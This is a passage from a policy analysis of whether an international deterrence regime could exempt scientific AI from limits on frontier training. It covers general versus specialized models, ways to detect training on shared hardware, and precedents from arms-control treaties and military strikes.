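Tests of scientific reasoning in words give similar results to tests in mathematics. On *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark of experimental science, 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3 percent and four science-specialized models averaged 25.0 percent. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) also found that strong general-purpose models gave the most correct answers, and concluded that the value of specialization depends on the task. That may explain why *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey across many sciences, reports that smaller specialized models often outperform large general ones.

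The clearest exceptions to dependence on general models are tasks whose answer is not text. *AI for Biologists* notes that AlphaFold can accurately predict an uncharacterized protein's structure from its sequence, while an agent that combines existing software cannot do so without AlphaFold or a related model. The weather models that beat official forecasts of hurricane tracks are narrow too. *S1-Omni* (2026) compares a scientific model with general-purpose ones on 66 tasks, including protein structures, spectra and the properties of materials, and finds the scientific model strongest overall. Its answers have to be coordinates, calibrated numbers or images, so its developers gave a shared language-model core a specialized output module for each kind.

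General-purpose models seem to be taking over reading, reasoning and writing code, especially where a computer can check the result, while narrow models still turn measurements into predictions. The two kinds increasingly operate together, so we can't learn much about which one science could do without by counting benchmark wins.

### Could a narrow model become a general one?

The weights of a scientific model are of little use for starting a frontier project, though a deterring state might worry that an exempt project was a disguised attempt to do so. The protein model ESM2 cannot score a change in a DNA sequence or answer a question in English, because its vocabulary contains only amino acids. A weather model's inputs and outputs are numbers on a grid.

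To turn a scientific model into a language model, someone could replace the input and output layers and keep the deep ones. The LOGOS experiment found that the benefit of inherited weights lay in those deep layers, but it transferred weights from language to science, not the reverse. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* found that a network first trained to remember strings of bits did better on new kinds of data than a random one, but worse than one trained on language. Weights trained on proteins might similarly be a better starting point for a language model than random ones.

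The possible gain is still tiny compared with what a frontier project needs. Suppose, very generously, that every operation spent on Evo 2 counted in full towards training a language model. Then it would supply

2.25 × 10^24 / 5.0 × 10^26 = 0.0045

or less than half a percent of the computation behind Grok 4. The data would help even less, since a language model learns its facts and its reasoning from text. ESM3's dataset holds about 771 billion tokens and Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion, so even if protein data were a substitute for text, there would not be enough of it.

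Skills transfer much better. The engineers who trained EDEN know how to keep a thousand processors working together and recover when some fail. The Evo 2 team learned to train on sequences of up to a million letters, which poses some of the same problems as training on long documents. Scientific and language models often use identical software, and they will do so more often if other developers take Li and colleagues' advice to build scientific models with the same architectures, training methods and serving systems as language models.

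The leading American and Chinese companies already have thousands of people who can train large models, so they would learn little from a protein project that would help them pursue superintelligence. A country without a frontier project could gain more, because a large genome model would give its engineers a legitimate reason to practise training large models. To pursue superintelligence, the country would still need the text, the chips and a training run at least a hundred times larger.

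The quickest way to make a narrow system broad is to connect it to a general model. Cai and colleagues mention ChatNT, CellWhisperer and BioReason, which feed a biological model's internal representation of its input directly into a language model, so that a user can ask about a cell in ordinary English. The combination is no more dangerous as a general system than the language model alone, because all the breadth comes from the language model. An institute with an exempt protein model could make this change in weeks, much faster than it could broaden the model by gradually extending its training, which is what worries critics of exemptions. A sensible exemption would cover the biological model and leave the language model under whatever rule already applied to it.

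### What would happen if frontier training stopped?

If deterrence kept anyone from training a more capable general-purpose model but scientists could still use the existing ones, weather, protein-structure and genome models would keep improving, because they depend on measurements and on training runs far smaller than those at the frontier. Some progress needs no training. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) describes a method that improves the predictions of already trained protein models by adding evidence from evolution and the protein's structure, though it remains weak at predicting how viruses escape immunity.

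Models adapted from language models would also continue, starting from the versions that people had already downloaded. The extra training is cheap. LOGOS has up to 8 billion parameters and its training data comes to 44.87 billion tokens, so by the usual formula one pass takes

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (44.87 × 10^9) ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP

One pass of the largest C2S-Scale model over its roughly one billion tokens takes less than a tenth of that compute. Both amounts are far below the 10^23 FLOP that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow for further training of existing models. These projects would still lose the chance to switch to a better starting model. The LOGOS comparison suggests that this loss would be modest for small models, while Intern-S1-Pro's results suggest that it could be larger for models that reason about biology in words.

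If general models stopped improving, scientific agents would be affected most, although not immediately. Numina-Lean-Agent solved 4 of the 12 Putnam problems without its tool for drafting informal proofs, 11 with it, and 12 once it could also hand parts of a problem to separate agents. Its main model was the same throughout, but some of the helpers were other general-purpose models. Gottweis and colleagues found no sign that Co-Scientist's hypotheses had stopped improving as it used more computation. Developers could therefore get more out of existing models for some time, but they would eventually run out of such improvements. Both teams name better underlying models as an important source of future gains. Liu and colleagues, who built Numina-Lean-Agent, consider it a main advantage that they can upgrade the agent simply by replacing its base model.

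The harm to science would vary by field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, observes that in mathematics a computer can check a candidate solution almost for free, whereas a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A mathematician who lost the next generation of models would probably notice within a year. A biologist with a backlog of hypotheses from Co-Scientist might not notice for much longer, because laboratory space would still limit how many could be tested. Biologists could lose more once automated laboratories made experiments cheaper, because their progress would then depend more on the supply of good ideas.

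An exemption would do less to strengthen deterrence if scientific systems depend on general models. In the earlier illustration, an exemption that preserved scientific AI worth 15 lowered the chance of successful sabotage needed for deterrence from 67 to 57 percent. If a third of that value depended on continued progress in general-purpose models, restraint would preserve only 10, and the required chance would be 60 percent. The more Kohli and Matias are right about general agents, the less a government would gain from restraint in exchange for a promise to spare narrow systems.

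## Can a rival tell scientific work from frontier AI on the same chips?

Even scientific models built independently of general-purpose ones usually train on the same chips. A processor that multiplies matrices for a chatbot does it equally well for a genome model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on verifying AI agreements, calls computing power much more dual-use than fissile material or even the tools for making DNA. A rival that wanted to spare scientific work would have to find out what a given set of chips was doing, then stop one user without stopping the others.

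### Who shares the hardware?

The largest American programme for scientific AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It opens the Department of Energy's supercomputers and data to researchers who train scientific models and build AI agents. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) describes nearly 300 projects in energy, discovery science and national security. A list of exempt American projects based on this programme would therefore mix civilian and national security work.

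The US Department of Energy uses its supercomputers for general AI models as well as narrow ones. Argonne National Laboratory has used its Aurora supercomputer to develop AuroraGPT, a language model for scientists trained on general text as well as research papers. In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory arranged to run OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos will also get two new machines, Mission for classified nuclear weapons work and Vision for open research, according to the department's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). Both will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which Nvidia also sells to frontier AI companies.

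Companies have a growing share in these machines. In *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), the department reports billions of dollars in public-private partnerships in the first year. When it announced new supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in October 2025, an official told Reuters that companies would supply the machines and capital and share the computing power with the department.

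European centres also run scientific work and language-model training on the same machines. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Scientists use it to simulate the global climate in fine detail and to train language models for European languages. Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 similar chips, supports medical research and has also been used to train a language model that works in Welsh.

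China's government wants science and general AI to advance together. The "AI Plus" guidelines its State Council issued in August 2025 put science first among the fields that AI should transform, and call for large scientific models. One such Chinese model, Intern-S1-Pro, covers many sciences as well as ordinary language, so a foreign analyst could reasonably classify it as either scientific or general AI.

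Customers normally share commercial clouds. Evo 2 was trained on more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Amazon's cloud, which Anthropic also uses.

Whether a scientific machine could also serve a frontier project depends mostly on its size. The table below shows how long each machine would take to complete two training runs, calculated by dividing the operations in each run by the number the machine could perform per second. It assumes that the European chips, which resemble the H100, each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and that the newer chips in Solstice each perform 10^15. Solstice is a 100,000-chip machine that the Department of Energy announced for Argonne in 2025.

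| Machine | Chips | Time to repeat Evo 2's training | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 12 days | 7 years |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 3 days | 20 months |
| Solstice, as announced | 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 months |

These times assume that one project gets the whole machine, which scientific centres rarely allow. On these figures, a rival could be fairly relaxed about Isambard-AI. It would have more reason to worry about Solstice, because a government could turn that machine over to a frontier project for two months without buying any chips.

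The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not distinguish scientific work from frontier AI. It allows at most 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. A standard server holds eight, so a university department with three servers would be over the limit. Isambard-AI has about 340 times the limit and JUPITER about 1,500 times. In practice, the rule would put every supercomputer that relies on AI chips under monitoring, whatever it is used for.

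Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring to replace some of the visits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Their rule would bring foreign inspectors to a machine at Los Alamos that simulates nuclear weapons, and the United States would be very unlikely to accept that.

### What could a rival see from outside?

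Without access to a site, a rival can still estimate its size from satellite images of its buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling. The 1,008 chips that trained the genome model EDEN would therefore have needed about 1.4 megawatts if they were H100s. A cluster of 200,000, about the number xAI had in Memphis when it released Grok 4, would need 280 megawatts, so a rival could easily tell the two sites apart.

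The size of a site is a good guide to whether it runs scientific work or frontier AI only when the scientific work isn't sharing the site. EDEN's chips would use less than 1 percent of the power at a large commercial datacenter, and a rival couldn't see their work from outside.

Total power is also a poor measure of how much computation a machine has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines a case in which an inspector trusts the power meter but not the operator. The energy an operation uses depends on the type of number and the way the chip runs, so the same amount of electricity can support very different amounts of computation. In the worst case on Nvidia's A100 chips, the inspector could not use the meter to rule out hidden computation somewhat larger than the machine's entire declared capacity.

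The hidden amount fell to about 6 percent of capacity when the inspector could also rerun the declared work and impose further restrictions. That might be tolerable on a small scientific cluster, but on a machine like Solstice, 6 percent of the working capacity assumed above would be nearly 2 × 10^26 operations a year, or about eighty Evo 2 training runs.

### Can instruments detect training?

Closer measurements reveal more, because training follows a repeating pattern. Each step ends with an update to the model's weights, which doesn't happen when a model is only answering users. When thousands of chips train together, they also pause at the same time to exchange results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

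*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs only two power readings a second, so inspectors could fit a meter to an existing building.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about three alarms a day at a site with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this by combining the evidence from many periods, and the combined test raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. A bigger problem for science is that the detector responds to any regular cycle of the right length. Supercomputers run many other programs that repeat a calculation, and these could set it off. The method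 also still needs a test at a real datacenter, since the data were simulated.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished between training a model, running one and doing non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even when the models were new to it. The probe belongs to the inspector, so the operator cannot simply falsify its readings. However, someone has to install it and probably watch over it on site, which a hostile intelligence service could hardly do unnoticed.

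*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, memory use and power. Across nine types of chip, it was 98.2 percent accurate in separating AI training from other work, including conventional scientific computing such as simulations of bodies moving under gravity. At weather services and materials laboratories that still run a lot of physics simulation, an inspector could use this method to confirm that those jobs aren't AI training.

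Even so, the classifier wrongly labelled about 3 percent of non-training samples as training. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest attempts at disguise. The results hold only if operators cannot tamper with the readings, and the hardware to guarantee that is still under development.

### A genome model and a language model

These three studies are about detecting whether chips are training a model. A deterring state would also need to know what kind of model, because even a perfect training detector would flag the scientific projects the state had promised to spare, such as those at genome institutes.

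Rahman and Tajdari deliberately grouped all training together, from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded seventeen AI models, all of them language models. So neither study can show whether a protein model has a recognizable signature of its own.

The best evidence that a rival might be able to tell them apart comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022). In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, they tried to identify which of 26 neural networks was running on a research cluster. With one minute of chip readings, their best method was right 93 percent of the time. The networks included the language model BERT and two designs that chemists use for molecules, SchNet and DimeNet. Different architectures evidently produce different readings, so an inspector might be able to distinguish a materials model built as a graph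 network from a language model.

But only about 130 of the 3,430 jobs were graph networks. A method could have got nearly all of them wrong and still scored above 90 percent, so the overall score is weak evidence that it can identify scientific models. Also, nobody on the cluster was trying to hide anything, and the software only had to choose from a fixed set of known networks.

The hardest case is a scientific model with the same architecture as a language model, such as the protein model ESM2, which is a transformer like BERT. If a protein model and a language model of this kind were the same size and trained on sequences of the same length, their chips would do almost the same arithmetic in the same order. They would still differ at the last layer, where a language model scores tens of thousands of possible tokens and a protein model only a few dozen. That difference might be faintly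 detectable in power or memory readings, but none of these studies looked for it. Evo 2 would be somewhat easier to recognize because it mixes attention with convolutions, but language models can use that design too.

Network traffic also may not distinguish scientific work from frontier AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could recognize frontier training by the number of chips, their steady use at near peak speed, and the pattern of messages between them. Training a large genome model would involve the same steady use and similar messages. Inspectors would have to rely on the number of chips, which would distinguish the two only while the largest scientific runs remain far smaller than frontier runs.

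Inspectors would learn much more from the training data than from the code, because the same training program can accept DNA or English. A model cannot learn to write software from a file that contains only the letters A, C, G and T. The inspectors would also have to confirm that the operator used the declared file. They could take a copy of the model saved partway through training, repeat a few steps with the declared data, and check that the resulting weights match the operator's.

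Repeating 1 percent of Evo 2's training would take a modest amount of compute, about five days on 128 H100s. But Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that partial reruns need a datacenter that all parties trust not to leak the work, and say this would be hard to achieve. A drug company would worry about leaks of its unpublished compounds, and a hospital about leaks of its patients' records.

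The finished model's outputs are even simpler to check, since a few questions outside its scientific field would expose a general-purpose model. But by then, a rival that feared the model would have missed its chance to interrupt training. Inspectors could instead test saved copies during training.

| Sign | Access needed | Does it distinguish training from other work? | Does it distinguish a genome model from a language model? |
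|---|---|---|---|
| Size and total power | None | No | Only if the genome model has its own site |
| Rhythm of the site's power | Meter at the building | Yes, at least 96% in simulation | Probably not |
| Current to a chip | Probe at the chip | Yes, 97% | Untested |
| The chip's own readings | Tamper-proof reporting | Yes, 98.2% | Possibly, if the architectures differ |
| Network traffic | Equipment inside the site | Probably | Mainly by scale |
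| Code | Inspection | Yes | Not reliably |
| Training data, with partial reruns | Inspection and a trusted datacenter | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs | Use of the model | Does not apply | Yes |

A rival needs the operator's consent or very successful espionage to get the best evidence of whether chips are running scientific work or frontier AI.

### Checking work against a declaration

Inspectors could ask each operator to declare its work and then look for anything else, so they would not need to recognize every kind of model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one chip. A detector learned the electrical pattern of the declared work, which consisted of running a language model and sitting idle. It then flagged at least 99.9 percent of samples containing hidden training, although it had been given no examples of training. Over a day of continuous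 monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This would suit a laboratory that only runs finished models, such as a hospital that uses AlphaFold. An institute that trains models is harder to monitor because training would be part of its declared work. When Kimpson included some training in the recordings of permitted work, the detector stopped flagging other training as well. A monitor set up to let an institute train a genome model might therefore also fail to flag the training of a language model.

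The variety of scientific work also makes it hard to recognize. When a declared task was missing from the detector's recordings, the detector flagged every sample of it, and recordings from a single day matched the same work poorly on other days. The test covered only three kinds of work with one small model. A national laboratory serves hundreds of projects, many of which change their code every week. Inspectors would have to keep recording new patterns or put up with constant false alarms.

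An alarm in this system means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which calls for an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. Investigating is reasonable under an agreement that provides for inspectors, but a state that relies on covert sabotage has no inspectors to send, so it would have to act on the alarm or ignore it.

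### Could a frontier project pass as science?

Most of this research assumes that a dishonest operator would hide that it was training a model. Under an exemption for science, the operator could admit to a large training run and lie only about its subject. Power meters and current probes would then confirm the training run, which the operator had already admitted.

A genuine scientific programme would make the lie easier to believe, because it would give a government a good reason to buy chips, build substations and hire engineers. The deception could also be partial. If a few of a centre's three hundred projects were false, its director could sincerely describe it as a scientific institution.

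Honest labels can mislead too. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) presents 18 new projects as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". The phrase seems to mean AI in research generally, since the programme's subjects include energy and discovery science. But a Chinese analyst told to watch for American superintelligence projects would find 297 listed on a government website after the programme's first year. A deterring state could not sensibly treat either "science" or "superintelligence" in a project's title as evidence of what the project does.

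A project's computing scale is harder to lie about than its purpose. A 1,000-chip project would need about 40 years to repeat Grok 4's training, so falsely labeling it as scientific would hide little. The same label on a 100,000-chip project could hide an entire frontier training effort. Rivals could therefore exempt small projects largely on trust and require inspection of data and outputs for large ones, although better algorithms would gradually make small projects more capable.

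### When an attack stops the whole building

A rival that has correctly identified a frontier project could in principle disable it by tampering with its code or data, without harming a protein laboratory that uses the next row of servers. The overt attacks higher on the MAIM ladder would harm both projects, because they share the building's power and cooling. If the cooling failed, both projects' chips would slow down and then shut off within minutes. After a missile strike, the protein laboratory might wait months for new hardware.

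A short outage may harm scientific work more than the frontier AI project it targets. Large training runs save copies of the model at regular intervals, so a project that loses power for a day can usually resume with little more than a day's delay. A weather service can't recover by resuming where it left off, because a hurricane forecast is useless if it arrives after the day it covers.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts keeps its supercomputers in Bologna, at the same site as Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with nearly 14,000 AI chips. Researchers in Rome used Leonardo to train a language model called Minerva, which is small and poses no threat. But if Leonardo ever hosted a threatening project, an attack on the site's electricity supply could deprive much of Europe of its best forecasts, even if the attacker had sincerely promised to spare weather models.

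Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to place AI infrastructure far from population centres, which would reduce the number of people an attack might kill. Scientific supercomputers tend to be located where scientists work. Argonne's are in the suburbs of Chicago, and Isambard-AI is on the edge of Bristol. If governments use such machines for frontier training, they put a potential target near a city and near the other researchers in the building.

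### What would separate facilities cost?

A government could put exempt scientific work in separate datacenters. A rival could then promise not to sabotage those datacenters, which would be easier than promising to spare only certain programs in a shared one. Inspectors would have less to examine, and the number of chips at each site would limit what a dishonest operator could do there.

The chips needed to train a weather model cost little. A group of 128 H100s, which would cost $4 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, could repeat the training of Pangu-Weather, the largest weather model in Epoch AI's list, in nine days. The largest biological models need more chips. A centre could train a model like Evo 2 in 33 days with 2,000 H100s, worth about $63 million, not including the building and the network.

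Few research groups could justify that alone. At $2.50 per chip per hour, a plausible rental price, the same training run costs about $4 million in a commercial cloud. But a centre that served many groups could complete eleven such runs a year. If the chips lasted four years, they would cost about $1.4 million per run, leaving about $2.6 million for electricity and staff before the total exceeded the rental price. A half-empty centre would lose that advantage, and demand for very large biological runs has been modest so far. A country or group of countries could therefore afford a separate centre, but a single university could not.

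The size limit would also constrain misuse, since a 2,000-chip centre would need about 20 years to repeat Grok 4's training. To stop operators from combining groups of chips, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a very slow connection to the outside. That connection could deliver a model's answers but not coordinate training across groups. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, although advances in training over slow connections could weaken it. With 128 chips, an institute could still train any of today's weather models, but training another Evo 2 would take well over a year.

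Putting scientific work in a separate building does not protect it if the building relies on the same power station as a frontier datacenter, because an attack on that station would stop both. A 2,000-chip centre needs only about 3 megawatts, which a few diesel generators can supply, so backup power is much more practical for science than for a frontier project. Britain's Met Office has tried partial separation. Its newest supercomputer is housed in datacenters run by Microsoft but uses equipment reserved for weather and climate. This protects its forecasts from competition for computing time, though not necessarily from damage to the site.

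American policy is moving the other way, since the Genesis Mission brings companies, general-purpose models and national laboratories closer together. This gives researchers newer machines and better software, and they would lose some of both if the government separated the laboratories from the companies again. Separation would also do little for systems such as Google's Co-Scientist, which runs on Gemini. A laboratory could run an openly available language model on site, but it would still need Google's datacenters to use Gemini.

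## What happened to earlier exemptions for peaceful science?

The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the oldest in force since 1970, are all meant to restrict a dangerous technology while leaving peaceful research alone. Their members accepted the limits voluntarily, unlike the targets of a deterrence regime. But these governments faced a similar problem, because a medical laboratory and a weapons laboratory can own much of the same equipment.

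### The right to nuclear energy

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) of 1968 bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members also promise to exchange equipment and knowledge as fully as possible.

Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, runs these safeguards. Each state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and check that the quantities match what the state declared. For highly enriched uranium, they aim to notice if 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for one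 bomb, goes missing.

This exemption has held up fairly well. About thirty countries generate nuclear power, but only nine have nuclear weapons. Five of the nine had them before the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak because it does not specify which technologies count as peaceful. A plant that enriches uranium to the 4 or 5 percent that most power reactors need can use the same centrifuges to reach the 90 percent suitable for a bomb. A state can therefore build much of what it needs for a weapon under safeguards, then leave the treaty under Article X with three months' notice. A government could switch a scientific supercomputer such as Solstice to frontier training without any notice.

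Counting material partly carries over to AI, since inspectors could count chips much as they count fuel rods. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, frontier training needs thousands of them, and few companies can make them. But while inspectors can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample to see how close it is to weapons grade, they can't tell from a chip whether it last worked on proteins or on a general-purpose model. They also couldn't keep accounts of the models themselves, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and creates no shortfall like the one left by stolen uranium.

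### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals and to release natural gas from rock. Article V of the NPT promised other countries a share of the benefits. The nuclear powers would supply the explosions cheaply, without charging for research and development. Article II forbids the other members to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", because a device that can dig a harbour can also be used as a weapon.

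India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully, and India maintained that it had done so. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control nuclear exports. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, a physicist who had led the work, told an Indian news agency that the device had been a bomb.

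Countries then stopped using nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. The United States ended its programme in 1977 after 27 tests, some of which had produced gas too radioactive to sell. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred peaceful explosions and stopped in 1988. No country ever obtained one through Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Before that, in a 1976 treaty, the superpowers had limited any single peaceful nuclear explosion to 150 kilotons, the limit they had already agreed for weapons tests. They did this so that neither side could test a bigger bomb by claiming it was for excavation.

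The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further and banned all nuclear explosions. China had wanted an exception for peaceful ones, but got a clause that lets a future conference consider the idea, only by consensus and only if the explosions would bring no military benefit. The treaty has still not entered into force.

Peaceful nuclear explosions were easy to give up because they had achieved little. Weather and protein models have achieved far more, and their outputs are nothing like a superintelligence. Peaceful explosions are more comparable to a narrow system that does AI research, which could improve general-purpose models whatever its owner called it.

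Article V also contains a useful idea, which is to share a technology's benefits without sharing the technology. A state could similarly let foreign scientists use a general-purpose model through a supervised service while keeping the weights. The scientists would have to trust the state to continue the service, and the history of Article V is not encouraging.

### Banning purposes instead of substances

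Chemical weapons posed a different problem, because many of their ingredients are ordinary industrial goods. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A treaty needs to cover phosgene because it is a proven weapon, but banning it outright would close factories.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack. Its type and quantity must also fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Its great advantage is that it covers substances nobody has made yet, such as the new nerve agents that a drug-discovery model generated in 2021.

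The drawback is that inspectors have to judge intentions. The convention makes this easier by listing the most worrying chemicals, requiring companies to declare what they make, and sending inspectors to check. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest list. A member that suspects cheating can demand an inspection at short notice, but none has done so. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its government had used sarin in 2017.

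A test of types and quantities could roughly work for AI. A genome institute can justify 2,000 advanced chips and a dataset of DNA, but it would struggle to explain 100,000 chips or several trillion words of English. A large materials programme, though, might legitimately need more chips every year, and a state that wanted to hide a frontier project would choose a science with large needs.

### The Soviet biological programme

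The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses the same criterion but has no inspectors. It forbids biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that can't be justified for protective or other peaceful purposes. Quantity matters less in biology than in chemistry, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample within days. Pathogens resemble AI models more than uranium does in this respect.

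The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that Moscow set up in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Some of its staff did develop vaccines and medicines, but others worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

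Outsiders' one good clue was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American and Russian researchers could not study the outbreak together until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged a military cause in 1992. They then showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

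Firm evidence about Biopreparat came from people rather than instruments. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The United States and Britain raised the matter privately with Soviet leaders and arranged visits to some sites. A 1992 agreement promised wider access, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

Biopreparat is the most worrying precedent for an exemption based on a stated purpose. The Soviet government ran a huge, banned biological weapons programme under a civilian label for about fifteen years, using real medical work as cover. A frontier AI project would need fewer people, so there would be fewer potential defectors. Its power supply would be much harder to hide, but outsiders could see the buildings and still be wrong about the work inside, as they were with Biopreparat.

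Outsiders can also mistake a peaceful site for a weapons site. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, which produced a large share of Sudan's medicines. American officials said that a soil sample contained an ingredient of nerve gas, but they never published convincing proof that the factory made it.

Inspection does not always prevent such attacks. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed a research centre at Barzah in Syria. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had visited it twice the year before and reported no activity inconsistent with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The three governments evidently gave more weight to their own intelligence and to Syria's record of using poison gas than to the inspectors' findings.

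### Osirak

Iraq bought a research reactor from France in the 1970s and built it near Baghdad. The reactor, known as Osirak, seemed to have full legal protection because Iraq had joined the NPT, declared the reactor and accepted IAEA inspections. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started operating.

Israel argued that it had acted in self-defence. It believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs, and that Israel was the intended target. It also said that attacking later, once the reactor was working, could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The IAEA's director, Sigvard Eklund, replied that inspectors had found no breach of the rules.

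The UN Security Council sided with the inspectors. Its unanimous Resolution 487 condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. The resolution recognized Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear development and to redress, but imposed no sanctions. The IAEA stopped its technical aid to Israel for a time, according to Israel National News.

Later events gave each side some evidence. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack turned a hesitant programme into a determined secret one. On her account, the strike delayed one route to a bomb and sped up others. But after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much broader powers discovered a large enrichment effort, some of it at the same research centre the IAEA had been visiting. The IAEA had checked only what Iraq declared, so Israel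 had some reason to doubt the value of inspections.

An exemption for listed AI projects would have the same gap. Inspectors could confirm that a protein institute was training protein models but learn nothing about an unlisted datacenter. A rival that suspected the datacenter might then discount the inspectors' good report about the institute.

### The strikes on Iran

Iran's case is less clear-cut than Osirak because Iran's record gave other countries good reason for suspicion. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67 percent and keep a small stock if it accepted intrusive inspections. This was close to a conditional exemption, and the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. Iran then exceeded the limits and eventually enriched uranium to 60 percent.

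On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board's resolution, cites nuclear material and activities at three undeclared sites, dating back to a programme that ended in the early 2000s. The board said the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and American intelligence reports that year had concluded that Iran had made no final decision to build one. The board also supported a diplomatic solution.

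Israel attacked the next day. At the Natanz enrichment site, it destroyed an above-ground plant, the electrical substation and the backup generators. *Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* reported no sign of a direct hit on the underground hall, but warned that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there. A scientific datacenter with its own generators could be vulnerable in the same way. On 22 June, the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

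Both attackers claimed self-defence and said that diplomacy had failed. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025), Israel's foreign minister wrote that intelligence had confirmed an acceleration of secret weapons work, and cited the IAEA board's finding. The United States relied more on the Iranian regime's record of violence, and argued in *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (United States Mission to the United Nations, 2025) that there was therefore "no basis to believe that its claims of peaceful nuclear intentions are truthful".

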